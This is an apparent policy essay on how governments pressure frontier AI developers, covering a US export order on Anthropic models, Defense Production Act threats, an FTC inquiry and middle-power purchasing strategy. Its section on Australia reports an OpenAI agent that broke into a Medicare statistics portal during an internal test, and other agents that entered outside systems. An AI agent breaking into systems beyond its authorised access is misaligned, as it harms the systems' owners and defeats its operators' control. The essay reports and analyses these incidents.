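Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to some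 models, along with staff and computing capacity, though it had already been working with them for nearly two years. DW reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing controls.

The export order led to a change in a product sold to everyone in less than three weeks, which no Pentagon contract is known to have done. But Anthropic had much less reason to resist this change than the Pentagon's terms. It had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process, and better safeguards suited its own aims. None of Lutnick's three commitments concerns Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The episode shows how quickly the state can stop sales, but it doesn't show that an export order would have made Anthropic drop those limits.

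### How the order compared with a lost contract

A developer that loses a $200 million contract loses one customer, while the export order took away a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Even so, the immediate loss of revenue may not have exceeded $200 million. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter averaged about $127 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days, so the interruption would have had to remove about 8% of revenue to cost that much. Fable had been available for only three days before the interruption, and many customers could go back to Anthropic's older Opus models. Those who did paid half as much for each unit of output, according to FutureSearch, so Anthropic lost some revenue even from customers who stayed.

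The order's lack of an end date was the larger danger. At the second quarter's pace, losing 8% of revenue for a year would have cost about $3.8 billion, and rivals would have had that year to win over customers who wanted the best model.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the damage while the models were still offline. Its median forecast of Anthropic's recurring revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a share listing by that month from about 88% to 78%, and the bottom of its valuation range from $750 billion to $627 billion. FutureSearch therefore judged that the order had little effect on expected sales but made a very bad outcome more likely. This is only one forecaster's judgment, and Anthropic listed in November without a long delay.

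### Whether the order was punishment

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported speculation that Commerce was targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon, and found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Commerce often sends private letters requiring a license, but they usually concern chip sales to particular buyers in China. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Hegseth encouraged the speculation two days later when, according to Fortune, he boasted that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that every passing day proved it right.

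There is also evidence against retaliation. The report that set off the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and sales partners. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that the White House also asked OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of approved partners. However, this was a request, while Anthropic received an order that carried criminal penalties.

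If the order had nothing to do with the contract dispute, it wasn't leverage over Anthropic's contract terms. It could still raise r for other developers, because they saw what an official could do and can't be sure why he did it.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

In February, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and to fill them before anyone else's. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

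Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act's power to prioritize orders to get the government scarce goods ahead of other buyers. In March 2020, President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company was already preparing to do. In 2023, President Biden used another part of the act to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, but this did not require them to supply a product.

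It is much less clear that the government can use the act to rewrite a model's terms of use. The government could point to the law's broad language, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could point to the Commerce Department's rules for these orders, which generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government might answer that Anthropic had already written special terms for the military, so the limits were open to negotiation.

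The government's case also depends on what it wants. If it only wanted to use the existing Claude Gov for more purposes, it would be ordering a product that Anthropic already sells. If it wanted engineers to retrain Claude to refuse less, the demand would look more like an order for a new product. Anthropic could then also argue that the government was violating its free-speech rights by dictating its model's output.

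Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, so the judges in Anthropic's two lawsuits didn't have to settle these questions. The threat may remain. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Trump declined in June to rule out using the act against Anthropic, though he doubted he needed it. That account is weak, since it also reports that the two models were back by June 19, eleven days before Commerce lifted the controls.

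An insurer can only threaten to stop buying, whereas under the Defense Production Act the government would threaten to force the developer to keep selling to it, which would remove the developer's option of leaving the business.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. On September 30, a senior official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and such investigations can end in civil penalties (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). At the time, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*,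 2026).

No private customer could open an inquiry like this, so the power to open one is coercive. But an inquiry that covers several companies doesn't by itself show retaliation. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The agency had an obvious reason to act, since both companies had disclosed that their AI agents broke into outside systems. It had also examined both companies' partnerships with cloud providers in 2024, long before the Pentagon dispute.

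The claim of retaliation against Anthropic would be much stronger if the FTC demanded far more from it than from OpenAI over similar incidents, or penalized only Anthropic. The announcement came a day after both companies signed the White House Accord, which is evidence against the idea that cooperating with the president protects a company. It is only slight evidence, because the FTC had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

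### Where the supply chain designation fits

The designation falls between the two kinds of power, because it governs purchases but also binds third parties. Private buyers do something similar on a smaller scale. A bank can forbid its law firm to put the bank's files into a chatbot, and the firm will obey if it wants to keep the client. When the Pentagon tells Lockheed Martin not to use Claude in a weapons project, it uses its leverage as Lockheed's main customer to pressure Anthropic.

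Unlike a bank, the government can back its instruction with an official finding that the chatbot's developer threatens national security, and that finding can alarm companies that do no defense work. Of the losses Anthropic claimed in March, the Pentagon contracts therefore resulted from purchasing leverage, but the disrupted talks with financial institutions mostly did not. A bank is unlikely to pause a deal just because one of the supplier's smaller customers has left.

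### Whether every request carries a threat

Since the June order, a contracting officer who asks for an "any lawful use" term doesn't have to mention export licenses, because the developer already knows about them. If developers generally share the fear of selective enforcement that Anthropic described to investors, r is above zero in every negotiation, and even a trivial contract comes with substantial pressure.

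But developers haven't treated every request as that dangerous. Anthropic refused the Pentagon after an explicit threat and then sued. When GSA proposed its sweeping AI clause in March, suppliers objected and GSA narrowed it, although GSA answers to the same president as Hegseth and Lutnick. Altman publicly criticized the June restrictions, saying he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The force of the implied threat seems to depend heavily on who is asking and how much senior officials care.

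Courts can limit these powers, but slowly and not in every case. Judge Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic after 27 days, while the appeals court upheld the narrower designation. An export order is harder to fight because the 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves companies mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that Commerce exceeded its powers. The June order also lasted only 18 days, probably ending before a court could have given a final ruling.

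Congress can demand explanations. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*. They asked whether Commerce had followed the required notice process, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. They requested answers by June 26, the same day Commerce let Mythos partly return, but there is no evidence that the letter caused this. The four members can't lift an order themselves without Congress passing a law.

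The state's own need for the models may have been a stronger limit in June. Axios reported that removing Mythos weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Commerce restored it to approved organizations before the public got Fable back. Lutnick presented the final withdrawal as strengthening American leadership in AI. An administration that wants US developers to stay ahead of China can't keep their best models off the market for long without undermining that goal.

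These limits affect how long a coercive measure lasts more than whether an official can start one. Anthropic had other models to sell and enough cash to survive a few weeks without Fable. A startup with one model and a few months of cash might not survive the same order, so it would have much more reason to give in before an official issued it.

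## Whether middle-power governments gain leverage by buying

The US government can stop a US developer from selling a model abroad. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia have no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic, although their agencies and companies use these developers' models. These countries are middle powers, states with significant economic weight but no leading frontier developer. Policy writers disagree about whether buying more AI from these developers would strengthen or weaken them.

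Forethought, a research organization, argues that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more a developer loses by cutting it off. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends a bloc of middle powers that could credibly threaten to move to open-weight models or European chip designs if Washington restricted access. The economist Cristina Caffarra expects the opposite. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she calls tying European industry to US developers "a recipe for further capture".

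The same purchase can give a government leverage over a developer and make the government dependent on it. If a health service builds its work around Claude, Anthropic gains revenue it would miss, but the health service also develops habits that are hard to drop. Hirschman's question about who would suffer more if trade stopped applies here too. When a government doubles its use of a model, it doubles the revenue the developer could lose, but the government's potential loss may more than double if its switching costs rise faster than its use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that governments in that position will become reluctant to disrupt the services their citizens rely on.

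### What a joint purchase would be worth

Suppose ten governments each buy one million seats at $20 a month. Each would spend $240 million a year, for a total of $2.4 billion. That is about 3% of Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion on October 31, 2026. At the pace Anthropic grew that month, it would replace that revenue in about a week.

Together, the ten would still matter about as much as one of Anthropic's five largest customers. But governments might well pay less than $20. With a 40% discount, like the one Anthropic gave US agencies, they would spend $1.44 billion, or less than 2% of the run rate.

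Governments could in theory spend far more. According to Brookings, public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction each year, so $2.4 billion is about 0.1% of what they already spend. If they moved 1% of the total to a single developer, it would receive an amount equal to more than a quarter of Anthropic's current run rate. But most of that money pays for things AI can't replace, such as roads and medicines.

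Pooling can help even when the total is small, because some contract terms cost a developer about the same however many customers ask for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promise costs a developer $50 million a year to keep, that half of each government's $240 million is profit, and that the developer sees a 10% chance of losing the business if it refuses. Refusing one government has an expected cost of $12 million, which is less than the cost of the promise, so the developer refuses. Refusing all ten has an expected cost of $120 million, so it agrees. The group needs at least five members to get the promise.

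### What pooling would require

A developer's obvious response to such a group is to offer a few members a private discount. The members would therefore need to agree in advance on what they want, who negotiates, and what happens to a government that makes a separate deal. They would also need to be ready to all stop buying at the same time, which is much harder than signing a joint statement.

Brookings proposes that governments commit a set share of their purchasing in specific categories for a set period. They would let each other's companies compete for contracts, and major decisions would need a supermajority so that no single government could block them. Airbus worked partly because it had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and customers who placed binding orders. By contrast, Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud and data infrastructure, had a standards association, little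 capital and no product that any one party was responsible for.

Brookings mainly wants pooled purchasing to create customers for European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers, especially in robotics and critical infrastructure. World Trade Organization and EU procurement rules limit how far governments can discriminate against some foreign suppliers, though both have security exceptions. A group of governments that only wanted better terms from OpenAI or Google should face fewer legal obstacles, because it could invite every supplier to bid under the same rules.

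That group could also move its seats from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini, and this competition should help with prices, data handling and incident reporting. However, OneGov suggests that size helps less than one might expect, since it got US agencies very low prices but apparently no say over usage policies.

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed common purchasing rules in the Cloud and AI Development Act. The act would have public bodies consider factors other than price when they buy innovative cloud and AI systems, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many purchases.

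The US government might also object to a buyers' group formed by its allies. The United States leads Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that signatories can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is a Chinese-led organization, but the wording could also cover a buyers' group. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

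### What existing agreements commit anyone to do

Governments have signed many agreements with developers, but several of the best-known ones commit them to buy nothing.

| Agreement | What the government bought | What the developer promised | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Nothing under the memorandum | To explore uses in public services and continue safety research | No |
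| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Nothing under the memorandum | To explore public-sector uses, data centers and information sharing | No |
| Stargate UK, September 2025 | Nothing | To "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips | No firm commitment published |
| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | Mainly supplied a site, power and capital | To operate a data center with Oracle | Commercial contracts, largely unpublished |
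| Estonia and OpenAI, February 2025 | ChatGPT Edu for secondary schools | Access for students and teachers | License terms not public |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Nothing under the memorandum | To share research and follow Australia's expectations for data centers | No |

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) both describe themselves as "voluntary, not legally binding". Neither restricts what the government buys later, so Britain is free to threaten to buy elsewhere, but the memoranda also don't make government purchases conditional on anything the developers do.

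Britain arranged actual work with AI companies separately. Its technology department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with support for job seekers. The UK government says OpenAI's GPT-4o was already running in Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to government consultations.

Stargate UK is one of OpenAI's country partnerships, which mostly concern data centers. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that most of these partnerships are too limited to supply AI to a whole economy. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation, including copyright rules. A spokesperson said it would go ahead "when the right conditions" allowed long-term investment, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. The government had recently withdrawn a proposal to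 let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out.

Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the UK government, suggested in Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* that OpenAI might have paused the project to press ministers for clearer support. If so, OpenAI was using its investment as leverage over the government. But it may instead have been saving money. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reports that OpenAI wasn't planning to expand its main Texas data center either. OpenAI kept working with the British government on public-sector AI during the pause, so those purchases evidently weren't enough to keep the data center on schedule.

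The UK had also signed a technology memorandum with the United States, which came with £31 billion of investment pledges from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the memorandum's revival as only partial, with no agreement on Britain's digital services tax or online safety rules. Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital services taxes. A British minister who wants better terms from a US developer may therefore have to negotiate with the US government over unrelated policies such as the digital services tax.

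The UAE's arrangement is much more substantial. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that G42, an Emirati company, would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centers, so it is more a host and financier than a customer. Chatham House, a British think tank, says that aligning with a superpower gives a country advanced technology quickly but leaves it few options if the superpower's priorities change. The site also needs US permission for its most advanced chips.

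Estonia's deal is closer to an ordinary purchase. OpenAI agreed to supply an education version of ChatGPT, starting with 10th and 11th graders, but it did not announce that Estonia would have any say in how it trains or governs its models.

The Australian Government (2026) signed a broader memorandum with Anthropic. The two sides said they would explore helping the public service adopt AI, including by "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". This comes close to a government asking for influence over a model, but the memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no preference in procurement.

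### Australia after the Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent had first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

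OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay.

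A large customer could reasonably ask for a contract that prevents this by requiring the developer to notify a named official within, say, 72 hours of discovering that one of its models had entered government systems. The clause would have to cover every model the developer runs, including unreleased ones, because an ordinary software contract deals with the product the customer bought, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model without the usual safeguards.

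The government could also ask for remedies, such as payment for the government's investigation, access to the agent's logs and an independent check that the developer had found every affected system. It could reserve the right to suspend its use of the developer's products or end the contract if the developer reported late. Most of these terms would require little of OpenAI unless it had another incident, so even a small buyer might get them.

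Revenue alone would not give Australia much leverage. Buying the million seats in the illustration above would provide about 0.6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was more than $40 billion in July. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing past incidents. At that rate, it would spend over $180 million in a year, about three-quarters of what the million seats would bring in.

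Australia responded mostly with powers that a government has and an ordinary customer doesn't. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it set up a task force, partly to consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime, and that Albanese said the investigation would consider a referral to police. The government is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. There is no public sign that it threatened to stop buying from OpenAI.

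On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said the company would notify affected parties immediately, monitor new models more closely during training and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also supported mandatory reporting. Altman had declined to attend. Public accounts of the hearing mention no compensation and no change to a government contract.

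OpenAI might have promised much of this anyway. It had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and it was already under pressure in the United States. The hearing did get a senior executive to make specific public promises to the committee, but they are harder to enforce than a contract.

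The documents tabled in parliament on November 23 show another problem with leaving disclosure to a contract. On September 18, the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicize the breach without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to secure the portal. But if a contract let either side veto publication, the public might learn about a breach later. A law could require the developer to inform both the government and the people affected.

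Australia also could not avoid the risk just by changing suppliers. Anthropic told the inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, but its agents had broken into other organizations. The government also hopes that US developers will invest in Australian research, and it could lose some of that investment if it publicly broke with any of them.

### Assets that may count for more than purchases

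Some middle powers supply goods that developers and chip companies need more than they need another million subscriptions. Europe, Japan and South Korea provide the lithography systems that print chips, along with silicon wafers, specialized materials and high-bandwidth memory. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) considers such positions valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

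Brookings agrees that American companies depend on these supplies but warns against using them to apply pressure. The United States controls some equipment made abroad with American technology and could retaliate by restricting chips. A Japanese company that stopped selling materials would also hurt its own business. Few countries have this option, though Brookings credits Britain, Canada and Australia with other strengths, such as energy, research and critical minerals.

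The June 2026 cut-off is discouraging because it applied to Japan and South Korea, which supply chipmakers, as well as to countries that don't. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that US officials didn't seriously consider the effects on allies. A country's role in the chip supply chain may deter officials from harming it deliberately, but it can't deter harm they haven't considered.

Power and data-center sites appeal more directly to developers that are short of computing capacity. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year, more than six times what the ten governments in the illustration would spend on seats. Forethought suggests that countries host secure data centers in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, which would also strengthen the developers' position against their own government.

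But the country has to offer something attractive. Stargate UK stalled partly because British electricity is expensive. Safety matters too. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026. A host government can cut off a data center's power, and the developer can stop sending new models to the site, so each could make it much less useful to the other.

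Capital probably gives governments less influence than it did a few years ago, though Forethought also recommends investing in developers once they list their shares. At Anthropic's initial valuation, a 1% stake would cost about $15 billion, and the co-founders would still hold a majority of the votes. A government with that stake might profit, but it couldn't force Anthropic to guarantee it access.

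Data is harder to assess. Brookings thinks the records that Japanese and European manufacturers collect on factory floors would be difficult to replicate elsewhere. The manufacturers can let a shared model learn from these records without sending the raw data away. But a developer has less reason to make concessions once its model has improved, so the manufacturers should settle the terms first. Caffarra's objection to industrial integration is strongest here, because the developer could keep the improvement and sell it to the manufacturers' competitors.

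Controlling access to a large market gives governments more leverage than buying does. The EU has changed how big US technology companies behave by requiring them to follow its rules to sell there. This is mainly coercive public power rather than purchasing power, since the rules also apply to private sales. Using it can provoke retaliation, such as the tariffs Washington threatened over digital taxes. Brookings adds that Europe has relied too much on regulation and built too little technology of its own.

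Britain's most distinctive asset is the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. After it evaluated Mythos, many other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In May 2026, Australia agreed to share testing expertise with the institute (Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026)).

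Testing by the British institute helps developers because skilled outsiders can find problems they missed. It also shows the British government what a model can do, which helps officials write better contracts and laws. But the United States has its own testing center, so a developer that lost access to the British institute could still work with government experts there. The institute gives developers a good reason to keep Britain informed, but less reason to keep supplying it.

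### Mistral, Cohere and open-weight models

A buyer has more bargaining power if it has alternatives. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and any country can download open-weight models, including cheap Chinese ones. None of these matches the best US models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht describes open models as usually a generation behind, and companies like Mistral and Cohere as fast followers, which copy successful methods at lower cost. Brookings rates the Chinese open-weight models slightly higher, calling them "near-frontier".

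How much the gap matters depends on the work. Consult sorts consultation responses, a job that GPT-4o was already doing in 2025, so a government could probably use a current open-weight model for it. The gap matters much more when a government is defending a network against an attacker who is using a frontier model.

Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a frontier model is worth $240 million a year to a government, while an open-weight model is worth $150 million and costs $30 million to run. The open-weight model's net benefit is $120 million, so the government would pay at most the remaining $120 million for the frontier model. If the open-weight model improves until it is worth $200 million, that maximum falls to $70 million. A better open-weight model therefore strengthens the government's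 bargaining position even if the government never switches to it.

Having a national champion doesn't remove a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. According to Brookings, Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organizations, plans to train models for robots and industry on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Its first major model is due around fiscal 2028. According to South Korea's science ministry, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

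Leicht worries that governments will protect domestic champions by making civil servants and local businesses use inferior products. He gives the example of French civil servants struggling with a domestic substitute for Zoom. Such a policy would give the local developer revenue but make everyone who depends on its product less productive. He would have governments give champions limited support and keep buying the best foreign models.

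A serious attempt to catch up would cost far more than governments are now offering. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who interviewed him. That is $125 billion a year, about 50 times the cost of the illustrative purchase of ten million seats. In July 2026 the EU opened a tender for up to seven large computing centers and offered as much as €10 billion of public money. It hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors, and the first centers should open around mid-2028.

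### When Washington orders the cut-off

The June export order applied even to governments and institutions that already had access to Mythos. Winter-Levy reports that Anthropic had extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order. Geist (2026) writes in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* that Canada's cyber defense agency also had access through a program for trusted partners.

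A stronger contract with Anthropic would hardly have helped. Contracts usually excuse a supplier from delivering when the law forbids it, so a customer might get a refund but not access to the model. Switching to another US developer doesn't solve the problem either, because the US government can pressure that company too, as it did with OpenAI in June.

Leicht separates three risks for a country that imports AI: the supplier may raise its prices, provide less or cut the country off entirely. Governments can deal with the risk of higher prices by keeping several developers in competition. They can reduce the risk of getting less by using computing centers in different places and building some at home. He thinks they can't fully avoid the risk of being cut off, although they can run their most sensitive work on secure domestic systems and keep a weaker developer available among their allies.

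Forethought's argument about adoption is more convincing for the first two risks than for the third. A developer with many foreign customers has good reason to treat them well and to lobby Washington on their behalf. But US officials don't themselves lose revenue when they restrict foreign sales, and in June they accepted the disruption. They lifted the controls after 18 days, so foreign sales may help shorten a restriction even if they don't prevent it.

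Geist wants Canada to raise the matter with the US government, which gives the orders. The United States has said it won't renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and he wants Canada to use the coming negotiations to demand that Canadian companies face the same security requirements as American ones. If that fails, he would ask for priority over other allies when Washington decides who gets new models. A treaty could bind the US government, which a contract with Anthropic can't do. But trade agreements generally have national security exceptions, and Washington would presumably defend measures like the June order under one.

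In *The Moonshot*, Leicht goes further and argues that no economic interdependence truly binds the current US administration. He still thinks negotiated access is the best hope, but if frontier AI proves decisive and Washington stays this unpredictable, he thinks a country would need its own frontier model to have real sovereignty. Few governments can afford to build one as a precaution.

Middle-power governments can prepare for a shorter interruption much more cheaply. In September, *Labour warned UK at risk of foreign tech giants 'pulling the plug'* (Koopman, 2026) reported a warning that the British government had "no plan" for a foreign cut-off of systems behind critical services. The government could start by running an open-weight model on its own computers and testing it on the work that can't wait 18 days.
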